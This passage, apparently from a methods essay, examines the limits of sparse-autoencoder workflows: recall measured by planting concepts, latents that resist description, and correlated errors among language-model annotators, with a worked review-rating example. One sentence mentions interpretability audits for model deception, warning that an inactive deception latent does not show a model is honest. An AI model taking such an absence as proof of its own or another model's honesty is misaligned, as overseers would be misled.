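Researchers can directly measure what a workflow misses by planting concepts and counting how many it returns. They often do this with artificial vectors, and the results depend heavily on the settings. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the planted features with $k=20$ but 23.4% with $k=50$. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used artificial data with 16,384 features and SAEs with 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own.

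Artificial vectors cannot test the naming step, because their features have no meaning in words. A researcher can test it by planting concepts in real texts. The consumer group would copy its dataset and choose a concept that hardly any review mentions, such as a lost coat. It would use a language model to add a sentence about a lost coat to 100 reviews in the copy, and lower the ratings of those reviews by one star. It would then run the whole workflow on the copy, including SAE training, and check whether the confirmed hypotheses include the lost coat.

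Planting 20 concepts at once would make them compete for the 20 places on the list, so it is better to plant two at a time in ten runs. This is affordable, at about $0.40 per search on 20,000 reviews. If the searches find 12 of the 20 concepts, the estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. The group should plant some concepts in 20 reviews and others in 500, because the searches are most likely to miss rare ones. It can also check which step lost each missing concept. The SAE lost it if a probe on the embeddings detects the planted sentence but no latent does, and the selection step lost it if a latent responds to the sentence but the Lasso does not select that latent.

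The estimate will probably be too high for natural concepts, because a planted sentence about a lost coat is more explicit than a natural resentful tone, and because the group can plant only concepts that somebody thought of.

A second generator gives another estimate of how many hypotheses are missing. Suppose the SAE leads to 15 confirmed hypotheses and BERTopic to 10, with 6 in common. The SAE has then found 60% of BERTopic's hypotheses. If the two methods search independently, the SAE's 15 are also about 60% of all the hypotheses there are to find, so the total is about 25. Together the methods found 19, so about 6 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because methods that use the same embeddings will miss some of the same concepts. Having people read a sample of reviews is a more independent check than using BERTopic. Using a larger SAE is less independent, given what Engels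 and colleagues found.

Defenders of the workflow can reply that every method misses concepts and that SAEs should be judged against the alternatives. HypotheSAEs produced many more significant hypotheses than its rivals, and a researcher who would otherwise have had no list of hypotheses is no worse off for what it omits. Carlson adds that testing every latent, rather than a selection, greatly reduces the risk of missing an important "unknown unknown". This avoids losing concepts at the selection step, but it can't find a concept that has no latent.

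The first reply holds when researchers make claims only about what they found, but it fails when they draw conclusions from what they did not find. An editor who learns that surprise attracts clicks can use that result even if the list omits other influences, but a safety auditor who finds no active latent for deception cannot conclude that the model isn't deceptive. Chanin and colleagues warn about this use in particular, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

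### Latents that nobody can describe

Some latents predict the target, but no description fits them. Their number depends on the SAE and the pass mark. In WIMHF, the study of human feedback, an average of 12.4 of the 32 latents failed the description check. In the protein study, 124 of 141 failed the intruder test. In Chanin's audit, the descriptions for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents had a mean score of 0.839 for how well they predict when latents are active. Many descriptions could still fail, because the mean would be about the same if 80% of latents scored 0.90 and the other 20% scored 0.60.

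A description can fail even when the latent isn't noise. The latent may respond to several things or to a real pattern that has no short name, or the language model may have seen unhelpful examples. Discarding such latents biases the workflow toward concepts people already have words for, although finding unexpected ones is one of the main reasons to use an unsupervised method. HypotheSAEs keeps the best available description even if it is poor, but a poor description will often fail the held-out test, so the result is similar.

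Some researchers test latents before naming them, as Carlson did in the economics experiments and Wang and colleagues did when they steered GPT-4o. A latent can then count as a discovery even without a good description. In the neutrino study, several latents affected the direction estimate but matched none of the labelled concepts.

Peng and colleagues can reasonably answer that the unknown concepts they have in mind can be familiar ones, such as surprise, so the naming step loses only unfamiliar concepts, which they never promised to discover. Carlson has the more ambitious aim of helping researchers see beyond the "streetlight" of their own intuitions about what to measure. Requiring a language model to put each discovery into familiar words may partly confine researchers to those intuitions again.

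To find out how much information is lost when a latent is replaced by its description, a researcher can test each selected latent twice on the held-out texts, once using the latent's own values and once using annotations based on the description. The first test takes little extra work because it needs no annotation.

| Latent's own values | Description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the target | Predicts the target | An ordinary finding |
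| Predict the target | Does not | A real pattern with a poor description |
| Do not | Predicts the target | An unreliable latent that led to a good hypothesis |
| Do not | Does not | A false discovery, or an effect too weak to detect |

The researcher should try again to describe a latent in the second row, using different examples. If that fails too, the researcher can publish the texts that activate the latent most and report its effect without naming it. Readers may recognise something in the texts that the language model failed to identify.

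Movva and colleagues lost little or nothing on Yelp and Congress when they replaced the latents' values with annotations. But people have many everyday words for restaurants and politics, and activations inside a physics model may be much harder to describe.

### When the judge repeats the mistake

The held-out test also depends on the annotator. In the headline study, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o-mini applied them. If these related models misread texts in the same way, GPT-4o-mini's annotations will confirm GPT-4o's mistake.

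Suppose the consumer group has a latent that responds to exuberant language. Many of its top reviews are about birthdays, so a language model describes it as "mentions a celebration". Of the 3,000 held-out reviews, 200 mention one, and they average 4.0 stars, like the other 2,800. The annotating model marks these 200, but it also marks 100 exuberant five-star reviews that mention no celebration. The 300 marked reviews then average 4.33 stars and the rest 3.96. With a standard deviation of 1.3 stars, the difference has a z-score of about 4.7, so the hypothesis passes the test. More held-out reviews would make the false result look more certain. The description would get a good fidelity score too, because the judge marks the same exuberant reviews that activate the latent.

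These errors are dangerous because they depend on the rating. Random mistakes by the annotator would weaken true effects but rarely create false ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Peng and colleagues' paper, measured how often 71 language models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, they overrated models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

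Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as $n$ correlated ones is approximately

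$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which for these three models is 1.4. Ten annotations from small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

Choosing between two responses is a different task from marking a concept, so these figures may not carry over exactly. But shared errors also appear in other kinds of judging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even at high effort.

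A different annotator is still a useful check if its errors are different enough. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, so their disagreements are best used to choose which texts a person should read. Researchers who combine several annotators must also continue to treat each text, rather than each vote, as one observation. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, 1,000 votes on 100 pairs gave a z-score of 2.03 when treated as independent, but 1.52 when each pair counted once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only when votes were treated as independent.

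Adding more models cannot reveal an error that all of them make. Both Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking judges against a set of trusted labels. For the consumer group, this means having people annotate a random sample of the held-out reviews. Carlson cites several statistical methods for correcting estimates based on labels from a model. A simple version is

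$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(Y_i-\bar Y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-a_i)(Y_i-\bar Y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of held-out reviews, $S$ is the random sample of $n$ reviews that people annotated, and $Y_i$ is the rating. The model's annotation is $a_i$ and the human annotation is $h_i$, each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The result should be close to zero if the concept is unrelated to ratings. In the celebration example, the first term is 0.033. If people annotate 300 reviews, they will find on average ten exuberant reviews that the model marked by mistake. Each is one star above the mean, so the second term is on average −10/300, or −0.033, with a standard error of about 0.010, which cancels the first term and removes the false effect.

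This remedy is possible because the workflow produces plain statements. People can judge whether a review mentions a celebration, which they could not do for an unnamed latent. They will disagree about vaguer descriptions, such as "situations that evoke discomfort", so at least two people should annotate each text independently. If the annotators can't agree on what a description covers, the researchers should reword it and test the new version on reviews they have not yet used.
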